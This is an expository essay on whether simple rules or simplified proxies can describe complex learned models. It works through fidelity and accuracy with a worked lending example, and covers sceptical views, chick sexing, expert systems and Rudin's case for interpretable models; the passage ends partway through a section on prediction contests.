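# Can simple rules describe what a complex learned model does, and is a simplified proxy enough?

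## What it means to summarise a learned model by a rule

In machine learning, programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. A bank that wants to automate its lending, for example, can let a program find the pattern in the records of past applicants. The result is a model, which takes in the facts of a case and returns an answer. The most capable models today are neural networks, which can contain billions of numbers, and people disagree about whether anyone can briefly explain how such a model arrives at its answers. The disagreement matters in practice because a refused applicant may want a reason, and a regulator may want to predict what the bank's system will do.

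A trained model's *decision function* is its mapping from inputs to outputs. A person who judges cases has one too. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, write it as a function from the features of a case to a label. *Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) analyses the simplest kind, which turns several yes/no answers into one yes/no decision.

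As an example, an imaginary lender checks nine yes/no conditions for each applicant, such as having a steady job and no missed payments in the past year, and approves the loan when at least five hold. Nine conditions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers, so the whole decision function can be written as a table of 512 rows, half marked "approve" and half "refuse".

### How training produces a function that nobody wrote

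Suppose this policy exists only in the habits of an experienced loan officer, and the lender trains a network on the officer's past decisions. The network receives nine inputs, 1 for yes and 0 for no. It multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sums through layers of simple units ("neurons") to produce a score for approval. The weights start out random, so the score is useless at first. The training program compares the score with the officer's decision and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of these shifts, the network's answers match the records, though nobody has programmed the five-of-nine rule into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the training of today's general-purpose systems in the same way, with an algorithm adjusting the strength of the connections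 between neurons when the model makes mistakes.

The policy is now in the weights, but not in a form a reader would recognise. A single neuron can carry it out with nine weights of exactly 1 and a threshold of 4.5. Any nine weights between 0.95 and 1.05 work equally well, because any five of them add up to at least 4.75 and any four to at most 4.2. Countless sets of weights therefore produce the same 512 answers, and a larger network has many more ways to store them, with the counting spread over hundreds of neurons.

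On realistic tasks, the training procedure is far shorter than the network it produces. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Researchers can read every weight, rerun any computation and alter any part, which no biologist can do with a brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown and not built, and call it the paradox of the field that researchers have complete knowledge of the parts but no account of how the system as a whole does what it does.

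### The forms a rule can take

A *rule* here is a statement of when each output occurs, short enough for a person to read, remember and apply. Rules commonly take several forms, each with its own measure of size.

Perhaps the most familiar kind of rule is a list of if-then statements. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that a learning algorithm found in Florida criminal records. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences; it predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its size is three, the number of if-then statements. Rudin's example of a points score adds points for past arrests and for youth, subtracts one for being 40 or older, and converts the total into a risk between 11.9 and 95.3 per cent.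 Its size is five, the number of terms that carry points. In a decision tree, the answer to each question determines the next question, until the path ends in a "leaf" that holds the decision. People measure a tree's size by its number of leaves or its depth. The size of a short formula, such as a weighted sum of a few quantities, is also its number of terms.

These counts are rough. Guidotti and colleagues observe that a reader of an ordered list reaches the tenth statement only after checking that the first nine do not apply, so the average number of conditions checked per case may be a more accurate measure than the length of the list.

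The lender's policy belongs to another form, the "m-of-n" rule, which applies when at least m of n conditions hold. Psychiatrists use a rule with the same numbers when they diagnose borderline personality disorder in patients who meet at least five of nine criteria. According to *Cluster analysis of personality traits in psychiatric patients with borderline personality disorder*, 256 combinations lead to that diagnosis, and two patients may have only one criterion in common. An m-of-n rule covers all these combinations in one line, but the same policy looks very different in other forms.

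| Form | The lender's policy in that form | Size |
|---|---|---|
| m-of-n rule | Approve if at least 5 of the 9 conditions hold | 1 line |
| Points score | One point per condition, approve at 5 points | 9 terms |
| If-then statements joined only by "and" | One statement for every set of five conditions, otherwise refuse | 126 statements |
| Decision tree | One condition at a time | 252 leaves |
| Full table | Every combination of answers | 512 rows |

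The tree needs at least 252 leaves. It cannot approve an applicant who meets exactly five conditions until it has checked all five, because after four yeses the decision could still go either way. There are 126 ways to choose five conditions out of nine, and applicants with different sets of five cannot end at the same leaf. The path to that leaf would need a yes to every condition in both sets, which is more than five, and each applicant meets only five. So the tree needs at least 126 leaves for approval. The same reasoning, applied to applicants who fail exactly five conditions, gives at least 126 leaves for refusal. A tree that checks the conditions in order and stops at the fifth yes or the fifth no has exactly 252 leaves, so this is the minimum.

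The gap widens quickly as the number of conditions grows. A rule that requires at least 11 of 21 conditions still takes one line in words, but as a tree it needs 705,432 leaves. Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu (2023), in *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees*, study what happens when several trees may vote. For a majority of n conditions, a single tree needs on the order of 2ⁿ/√n nodes. With n trees the task is trivial, because each tree can test one condition and the vote counts the results. With n − 2 trees, each still needs at most on the order of n² nodes. All of these represent the same decision function, and their size depends on whether the form of description includes a way to count.

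Sometimes the tree does better than the points score. Suppose a lender approves people with a job if their income is high, and people without a job if their savings are high. A tree can represent this rule with four leaves, but no points score with a single approval threshold can. Having a job would have to add points, because high income alone is enough only for people with a job, and also subtract points, because high savings alone are enough only for people without one. Anyone who claims that a model has or lacks a simple description should therefore specify the form of description they mean, such as a tree or a points score.

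### Accuracy, fidelity and process match

A *proxy*, also called a surrogate, is a simplified model built to stand in for a more complex system. Three questions about a proxy can have different answers: whether it is right about the world, whether its outputs match the original's, and whether it works the way the original does.

*Accuracy* is how often a model's predictions are correct, such as whether the applicants the lender approves go on to repay. *Fidelity* is how often a proxy gives the same output as the model it stands in for. A proxy that exactly copies an inaccurate lending model therefore has perfect fidelity but poor accuracy. Guidotti and colleagues calculate both measures the same way, except that they compare outputs with true outcomes for accuracy and with the original model's outputs for fidelity.

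If all 512 combinations of answers are equally likely, a proxy that checks only one of the lender's nine conditions has a fidelity of about 64 per cent. The proxy approves everyone who meets that condition, while the full rule approves only those who also meet at least four of the other eight. Of the 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of answers to those eight questions, 70 contain exactly four yeses, 56 contain five, 28 six, 8 seven and 1 eight, which gives 163, or about 64 per cent. The proxy and the full rule agree equally often on applicants who fail the condition, because the full rule treats yes and no symmetrically.

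Now let the proxy take a majority vote over three conditions. It approves on four combinations, one with three yeses and three with two. After three yeses the full rule needs two more from the remaining six conditions, which 57 of the 64 combinations supply. After two yeses it needs three more, which 42 of the 64 supply. The agreement is

(1 × 57 + 3 × 42) / (4 × 64) = 183/256,

or about 71 per cent. The same method gives 79 per cent for a vote over five conditions and 86 per cent for seven. A coin toss would agree half the time, so the first condition is worth about 14 percentage points, and so are the last two together. The conditions that a short version omits are not a negligible remainder. (How much error brevity forces in general is a matter for formal results, which come later.)

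These percentages depend on the population as well as the proxy. Real applicants with steady jobs probably also tend to have savings and clean records, and the more strongly the answers are correlated, the better a short version matches the full rule. If all nine answers were always the same, one question would reproduce the rule perfectly.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how much a proxy's fidelity and accuracy can differ. He trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear proxy, a weighted sum of the inputs, to the network's predictions. He scored the models by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect. The proxy scored 0.92 against the network's predictions (fidelity) but 0.67 against the actual costs (accuracy). The network itself scored 0.87 against the costs, and a linear model trained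 directly on them scored 0.78. Some shortfall between the two linear models is to be expected, because the one that best fits the network is in general not the one that best fits the costs, and the size of the gap here comes from one network and one dataset. Still, someone who wanted a simple formula for forecasting these costs would have done better to fit it to the costs directly. In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, the proxy's fidelity was about 0.65 in both middle-income and high-income areas, but its forecasts were worse than the network's in middle-income areas and better in high-income ones.

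*Process match* concerns whether a proxy reaches its outputs in the same way as the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching outputs "behavioural" faithfulness and matching intermediate steps "explanatory" faithfulness. The lender's 252-leaf tree and the single neuron give the same answers for all 512 input combinations, so each has 100 per cent fidelity to the other. But the tree stops at the fifth yes or the fifth no, while the neuron always adds up all nine inputs.

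With real data, a proxy can mislead people about something as important as whether a model uses race. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a proxy that uses race may imitate the model's predictions fairly well. A judge who read the proxy as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model takes race as an input.

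In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models yes/no questions about short passages, then deleted the text one sentence at a time and recorded how far each deletion moved the answer. For the median pair of models, one model's confidence in its answers accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the other's, compared with 45 per cent for the effects of the deletions. Models that gave the same answer often differed in which sentences supported it. Part of the 72 per cent reflects mere agreement on yes or no. The gap narrowed among questions with the same correct answer, and sometimes reversed where both models were right. Deleting sentences also shows only which inputs matter to a model, which is just part of how it works inside.

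Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even if the network predicted repayment very well and the proxy described the network perfectly, this would not show why people repay. Accuracy is how well the model matches outcomes and fidelity is how well the description matches the model, so evidence about what causes borrowers to repay has to come from elsewhere.

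### One decision or all of them

A *global* explanation accounts for a model's behaviour on all inputs, while a *local* one accounts for a single decision. A local explanation can be short even when the global one is long. The lender's policy takes 126 lines to write as if-then statements, but an applicant who has failed the first five conditions needs only those five to see why they were refused, regardless of the other four. Rudin makes the same point with a loan model that might contain hundreds of reasons for refusal, where the bank needs to show the client only one that applies.

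What counts as an explanation also depends on who is asking. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, note that "the algorithm said no" may be a reason for a refusal without explaining it. They hold that an explanation must address the purpose of the question and leave the person better able to act, but need only approximate the truth. A simplified proxy could therefore count as an explanation, though Besold and Uckelman do not say how close the approximation must be.

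Researchers compute the fidelity of a local account only on inputs near the case in question, according to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), and it can differ greatly from global fidelity. An applicant who meets all nine conditions would still be approved with up to four answers changed, so even the proxy "approve everyone" has perfect fidelity in that neighbourhood, though only 50 per cent overall. For an applicant who meets exactly five conditions, five of the nine possible single changes lead to refusal. Researchers who build local proxies for real models, using methods covered in a later section, have to choose how wide to make the neighbourhood.

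### Three views, and the questions they answer

One view is that a large network's decision function is too complex to summarise simply, so any rule a person could keep in mind must leave out much of what the model does. Another is that the complexity is often unnecessary because simple rules work as well. A third argument, drawn from weather prediction, is that a simplified model can be useful even when nobody understands the whole system.

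People who hold these views often think they disagree, and sometimes they do, but they may also be answering different questions. One is whether a short rule in a stated language can match the model on every input, which is a question of fidelity. For the lender, such a rule exists if the language allows counting, but not if it allows only trees. Another is whether a different simple model would do as well, which is a question of accuracy. A vote over five conditions disagrees with the lender about one time in five, but it might predict repayment just as well if the lender's other four conditions have little to do with who repays. A third is whether a rough model is useful, which depends on the purpose. Agreement of 71 per cent might help a broker decide which clients to send to this lender first, but it would be a poor basis for telling one of them why the loan fell through.

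## The view that some learned models have no simple summary

The lender's policy takes 512 rows to write as a table but only one line as an m-of-n rule. Sceptics doubt that any form of description would be similarly short for a large network. They think a rule short enough to remember must be wrong about much of what such a network does.

### Three rules for tic-tac-toe, an unknown number for Go

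Lillicrap and Kording argue for this view by comparing two board games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules, ranked by importance, never loses. In Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge at a glance how good a position is. Unbeatable play would take a very large, unknown number of rules, and Lillicrap and Kording think writers of instructional books have largely failed to distil the game.

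They add that the rules of Go are "heavy tailed", meaning that after any small number of rules, the rest still carry a lot of information about how to play better. As an invented example, if each rule in a list is half as important as the one before, the first three carry 87.5 per cent of the total importance and the first ten carry 99.9 per cent, so a reader who stops at ten loses almost nothing. But if there are a million rules, and the second is half as important as the first, the third is a third as important as the first, and so on, then the first three carry 13 per cent, the first ten 20 per cent and the first thousand 52 per cent. A ten-rule summary of this second game could be true and still leave out four-fifths of the total importance.

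Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty partly to the number of possible games. Even counting only reasonably probable games, with 800 moves and 100 options per move, they get 10¹⁶⁰⁰. Advice that rules out half of them still leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. But a game can be played in a vast number of ways and still have a short winning rule. For example, if two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a heap of 1,000, and whoever takes the last counter wins, there are more than 10²⁶⁴ possible games, yet the rule "leave a multiple of four" wins from every winnable position.

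Go has a perfect one-line rule, which is to play a move that wins whatever the opponent does. A short program could apply it by working through every continuation, but in practice it would never finish. So the claim about Go must be about rules that a player can apply in a reasonable time. The main evidence for it is that players have searched for centuries without finding a short set of such rules.

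### Knowledge that comes from the world

Lillicrap and Kording give a different reason why networks that recognise objects have no simple summary. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts do not follow from any general principle, so a person or a network has to learn them one at a time. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object, with many such facts about each. Most of the information in a working model therefore comes from a world that does not compress, and the model can't be much simpler than what it has learned. A short model can work where the world is simple, as it does for the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when the head turns.

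Engineers' attempts to shrink networks give this view some support. According to the same paper, engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller versions were no easier for people to understand. That was the state of the art in 2019 and may not be the limit of what is possible.

The balloon argument does not carry over to Go. AlphaGo Zero, a program that the company DeepMind announced in 2017, started from the rules of the game and learned only by playing against itself. Those rules fit on a page, so its weights hold no store of peculiar facts about the world. They hold the results of an enormous amount of calculation. Nobody can derive the facts about balloons from anything shorter, whereas good Go moves do follow from something short, by a route too long for a person to work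 through. (Theorems about description length and about computations without shortcuts come in a later section.)

On this account, people can understand only the measure of error, the method of adjusting the weights and the code that defines the network. Engineers who know these can change them and predict some of the effects. This knowledge is less useful to a refused borrower, because the same training code, run on another bank's records, would produce a different lending policy. Nobody can learn from the code alone why this bank refused the loan.

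Lillicrap and Kording also set a demanding test for a real summary of a trained network. It would have to be in a language that let programmers write a powerful image recogniser or Go player without training a network. A description could fall well short of that and still help someone predict what a network will do.

### Hinton's pedestrians and a terabyte of weights

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the sceptical view more briefly in a 2018 interview. If there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, he said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". The reasoning is that if such rules existed, people would have found them, and programmers could then have written a pedestrian detector without training a network. Nobody managed to, so there are no such rules, and a network that succeeds at the task cannot be following them.

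The steps follow from one another, but the argument relies heavily on the assumption that people would have found the rules. Hinton was also discussing the question "Why did it think that?", which is about one image. If his conclusion is right, it rules out a simple global explanation but allows short local ones, like the refused applicant's.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott quote the remark in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay against trying to explain networks neuron by neuron. Their own argument starts from size:

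1. The abilities of an advanced model are stored in its weights, which take up terabytes.
2. An explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.
3. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller model could probably do the same work, and nobody would have needed the large one.
4. A paragraph therefore has to leave something out, and what goes is the long tail of edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer.
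5. Edge cases are often where risks arise, so a short explanation fails where safety most depends on it.

The paragraph would have to be about a billion times smaller than the weights, but that ratio exaggerates the problem because a file's size is only an upper limit on how much information it holds. A network of hundreds of neurons can carry out the lender's one-line rule. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves report that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. Even without this redundancy, a model may still be too large to summarise in a paragraph. An image network shrunk to 100,000 numbers takes up 100 kilobytes at one byte each, a hundred times the length of the paragraph, and today's language models do far more than label photographs.

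The third step is open to a different objection, which is that a paragraph is written for a reader who already knows a great deal. "It says yes when there is a person in the road" describes a good pedestrian detector informatively only because the reader knows what people look like. Nobody could build a detector from that sentence, so its brevity does not suggest that the detector is larger than it needs to be. But the sentence omits where the detector goes wrong, perhaps with a person in a costume or half hidden by a parked van. The objection therefore does not remove the worry about safety, which concerns such edge cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that looking for explanations leads learners towards general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions.

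### Polanyi's paradox and the expert systems

People had trouble putting skills into words long before neural networks. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, observed that "we know more than we can tell", which is now often called Polanyi's paradox. His examples in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) include cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how and may even have a completely wrong idea of how they do it. Similarly, people can recognise a friend at a glance, but almost any description they gave would fit millions of others. The British police at the time had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features that witnesses could use to assemble a likeness, but even that was only one clue among others.

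Programmers in the 1980s ran into the same difficulty when they built "expert systems". They interviewed specialists, wrote down what they heard as if-then rules, and had a computer apply them. Cheng (2026) says in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that these systems succeeded in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach to AI, because the rules captured only the shallowest layer of what the experts knew.

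Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, draws a more limited lesson in a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM. Hand-written knowledge failed for tasks such as recognising faces, which people do without a conscious theory of how they do it. In other areas, especially those that people designed, explicit knowledge exists and works. Kambhampati complains that researchers trained a system to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples when they could have given it the puzzle's simple rules. A task may therefore have simple rules even if researchers trained a network to do it.

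Polanyi's paradox also doesn't show that some learned models have no simple summary. It concerns what a skilled person can put into words, and Polanyi allows that someone may yet find out how cyclists keep their balance. Even then, cyclists would have known how to ride before anyone could explain it to them.

### A rule that took a minute to read

Chick sexing is a well-studied example. Hatcheries need to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching, when they look almost identical. Professional sexers do this with over 98 per cent accuracy at about 1,000 birds an hour. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

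The psychologist Irving Biederman tried on and off for almost two decades to work out how to tell male from female chicks in a published set of pictures of their genitals. He then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the parts that mattered. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) report in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* that the difference was then fairly plain. A bump about the size of a pinhead is convex in males and flat or concave in females.

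They tested the rule on 36 novices, all students or faculty members, who judged 18 pictures and got about 60 per cent right. Some of them then spent a minute reading a sheet on where to look and what shape to look for. Their score rose to 84 per cent, while those who got no instructions did slightly worse on their second attempt. Five professionals scored 72 per cent on the same pictures, but most of these showed rare and difficult types, and the professionals could not handle the birds as they normally would. After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals. The picture-by-picture correlation between the two groups' scores rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests but doesn't prove that both were relying on the same feature.

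So experts can use a simple rule for decades while a specialist in perception fails to find it. This weakens Hinton's assumption that people would already have found any simple rules for recognizing pedestrians. It doesn't refute his conclusion, because far more people have worked on computer vision than on the anatomy of chicks, and a failed search is stronger evidence that no simple rule exists when the search was thorough.

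The study also gives the sceptics some support. The sexers estimated they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and over three years, on average, to reach their best, 99.4 per cent. Several said the extra time went on learning the rare types. There may be a great many of these. One sexer put the number at 45 for each sex, and another had heard of more than 1,000. The last few percentage points could determine whether a sexer made or lost money. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer would have lost $8 per thousand birds at 95 per cent accuracy and earned $7.84 at 99.4 per cent.

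The one-minute rule also relies on the reader's ability to recognize shapes. The sheet describes the male shape as round "like a ball or watermelon" and one of the female shapes as pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. That is enough for someone who can see, but a programmer in 1987 would still have had to work out how a computer could find the bump in an image and judge its shape. Polanyi had made this point about teaching in general, arguing that a definition works only if pupils use their own intelligence to connect the words to the thing. A short rule for people can therefore exist even where a short program does not, which fits the history of computer vision. The failure to program a skill is thus weak evidence that nobody can describe it to a person.

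### Would a fully explained language model be an expert system?

Cheng tries to turn the history of expert systems into a proof about large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots. It is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a large language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that completely describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
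3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. History shows that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are precisely the ones that rules cannot fully capture.

The proof uses "expert system" in two senses. In the third step it means any set of readable rules that could exist, but the historical evidence in the fourth step is about the systems people actually built, mostly by interviewing experts. Those systems were weaker than today's language models. Concluding that every possible set of rules is also weaker requires assuming that nobody could ever write a better one, which is close to what the proof is supposed to establish.

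The argument also depends on how long a "human-readable" set of rules may be. A language model reads text in small chunks, and if there are 100,000 possible chunks, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of 20 chunks each. A table with one row per input would describe the model's behaviour on those inputs completely, and a person could read any row. Nobody could write out the whole table, but a list of the model's weights and arithmetic steps describes the same behaviour in far less space, and a person could follow the steps one at a time. If rule sets of any length count, then a complete one exists and is exactly as capable as the model, so the fourth step is false. If only short ones count, the argument could show at most that no short set of rules covers everything the model does. Lillicrap and Kording hold roughly that view, for better reasons than this argument gives.

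Cheng argues that if-then rules cannot capture variables that continuously affect one another, however many rules there are. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who carves an ox perfectly by feel. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has used, and so on in a circle.

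But short formulas often describe such systems. In Newton's theory of gravity, the motion of every planet depends on the positions of all the others, yet the law fits on one line. A language model also runs on a digital computer, which works in separate steps on numbers with a limited number of digits. Cheng compares rules to mosaic tiles that imitate an oil painting, and says that smaller tiles imitate it more closely. If so, the difficulty is again the number of rules needed.

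Even a sound version of the proof would show only that some of a model's abilities cannot be written as rules, not that all the valuable ones are among them. Cheng accepts that expert systems worked in some narrow fields, so what people could write down had value too.

New evidence also suggests why hand-written rules fell short. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), Kuang, Rong and colleagues had language models write Python programs to play Atari games and improve them using records of play and written feedback. The programs performed about as well as networks trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Explicit instructions can therefore be strong enough, at least for these games, and earlier ones may have fallen short partly because people are slow at writing and repairing them.

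These results provide less evidence about short rules. Jiayi Weng describes a similar approach in *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026) and writes that "a single rule is not enough". In Weng's approach, an AI coding agent maintains a system of detectors, tests and memory around the program that makes the decisions. A person can read any line of such a system, but may not be able to remember it all. Video games are also a favourable case, because programmers built their worlds from code.

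### What a partial description can do

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to the sceptics that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Potts argues that they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. This is a good reason to keep studying networks, but it doesn't show that the resulting explanation will be short.

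A more promising reply is that something with no complete short description may still have a useful partial one. The sceptics largely agree. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a simplified model of how people move their eyes might help to predict those movements, though they doubt that any compact model could actually do the harder things that brains do. Cheng thinks that local and approximate explanations are worth having because they can narrow the most dangerous blind spots. In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules, and say that they have used such patterns to make models more honest. (Later sections take up the comparison with weather and the record of these methods.)

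How useful a partial description is depends on how much of the task its first few rules cover, which varies by task. In the invented game with a million rules, the first ten helped little. One rule helped a great deal in chick sexing, where novices who had read the sheet scored about 90 per cent when Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is among real birds.

It also helps to know when a short rule is likely to fail. When the sexers were unsure about a bird, they asked colleagues to look and, if the colleagues disagreed, cut the bird open to check. But some edge cases don't look doubtful. In Biederman and Shiffrar's study, all five professionals mistook one female chick for a male because its bump looks convex in the picture, which under the rule clearly indicates a male.

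## The view that simple rules often work as well as complex models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, questions whether people need a large network at all. If a lender can find a five-line rule that predicts repayment as well as its network does, it can use the rule, and nobody has to explain the network. The rule has to predict repayment accurately, but it doesn't need fidelity, which means matching the network's own predictions.

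Rudin argues that neural networks and large collections of decision trees are often no more accurate than much simpler models on tables whose columns, such as age or number of missed payments, already mean something to people. After working on problems in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found a high-stakes one that required a model nobody could understand. She also thinks that explanations fitted to such a model afterwards can misdescribe it.

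### What counts as simple

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued the opposite, that accuracy and simplicity conflict, which he called the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the simple models Breiman considered were too weak. One was the linear model, in which predicted risk must rise or fall steadily with age, but the risk of re-arrest falls and then levels off. The other was the decision tree as built by CART, Breiman's own 1984 program. CART picks one question at a time and never checks whether a different tree of the same size would do better.

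Rudin's simple models fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Some are generalised additive models, which have a separate curve for each variable and add up the readings, so a person can inspect the curves one by one. Others are trees and rule lists that a computer chooses by minimising

share of past cases misclassified + λ × size of the model.

λ is the accuracy an analyst will give up to make the list one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the minimum is hard because the number of possible rule lists is enormous. A program called CORELS found it in under a minute for the Florida criminal records, using theorems that let it skip most of the candidates. It produced the three-rule list shown in the first section.

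### Three rules against COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. The CORELS list uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences. According to Rudin, the two have similar rates of false positives and false negatives on records from Broward County, Florida. Neither kind of model is very accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time in the same county, and that a formula using only age and previous convictions was right about 67 per cent of the time.

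The length of COMPAS also makes clerical errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

This comparison is weaker evidence about learned models than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS without using machine learning. Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it, so the three rules' success in matching it doesn't show that simple rules can match a network too complex to read. Rudin also cites more direct evidence from studies in which readable models predicted re-arrest about as well as standard machine-learning methods, for many types of crime and definitions of reoffending.

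### Rashomon sets

Rudin explains the success of short rules by the number of good models, without arguing that nature is simple. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this situation after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the *Rashomon set* as all models of a given kind whose error on the data is within a small margin θ of the lowest error any model of that kind achieves. If the best decision tree of a certain depth misclassifies 30 per cent of past borrowers and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree of that depth that misclassifies at most 31 per cent. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models of that kind that are in the set.

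When a high proportion of complex models are good, that can make it likely that at least one simple model is good too, provided the simple models are spread among the complex ones like a random sample. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 complex models are good. If someone draws 526 of them at random, the chance that none is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a per cent. If only 0.1 per cent are good, the sample has to be about ten times as large for the same assurance.

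Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is artificial. They also give a more realistic condition, that every complex model has a simple one close to it. A large enough cluster of good complex models must then include a simple one.

Without a condition of this kind, the existence of many good models does not guarantee that a simple one exists. Countless sets of weights make a network carry out the lender's policy, but these networks all give the same answers, and no small tree can match them. Semenova and colleagues therefore also use a version of the ratio that counts models with identical predictions only once.

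Analysts can rarely measure a Rashomon set directly, but similar scores from very different methods are a sign that it is large. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) gives a medical example in which the scores of two tree-based programs and a neural network differed by at most 0.033 on each of eight datasets, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The comparison included no readable model, so it suggests only that a search for one might succeed.

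### Why noisy data favour simple models

Noise here means variation in outcomes that the recorded facts do not determine. For example, two applicants may have identical records, but one repays the loan and the other falls ill and does not.

Suppose repayment follows the lender's nine-condition rule except that chance reverses a fraction ρ of the outcomes. A vote over five of the conditions disagrees with the full rule about 21.5 per cent of the time. When the two agree, they are right or wrong together. When they disagree, the full rule is right with probability 1 − ρ and the short one with probability ρ. The full rule's lead in accuracy is therefore

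0.215 × (1 − 2ρ).

Without noise, the full rule is 21.5 percentage points more accurate than the short one. Its lead falls to about 9 points if noise reverses 30 per cent of outcomes at random, and to about 4 if it reverses 40 per cent. The short rule still agrees with the full one just as often, but its mistakes matter less because the full rule is often wrong too.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, cite estimates that between 8 and 38.5 per cent of the labels in real datasets are noisy. They describe another route from noise to simplicity, which runs through the analyst's choices:

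1. Noise makes a model's error vary more from case to case.
2. The error on the training data then becomes a less reliable guide to the error on new data.
3. The analyst sees this when testing on held-back data and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, so an even simpler one may do as well.

Semenova and colleagues prove the first step for several kinds of noise. They prove the fourth for decision trees under certain assumptions, and they observed it on 19 datasets. When they added noise to four real datasets, the trees that performed best on held-out data became shallower. But the second step depends on the amount of data. In their formula, the gap between training error and true error shrinks as the number of cases grows, so a bank with millions of records has less reason to simplify than a clinic with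 a few hundred.

### Projects in which complexity gained little

Rudin came to her view while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the methods her team tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The readable models let power engineers spot mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than any change of method.

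Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, had told Breiman much the same in 2001. His models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well, and his additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. In 2018 the same company, by then called FICO, ran a contest in which teams had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and she reports that it was as accurate as the black boxes.

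The examples in this section come from people who favour simple models. One is the Fragile Families Challenge, an open competition that the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. The organisers gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship, for families whose results the organisers had held back.

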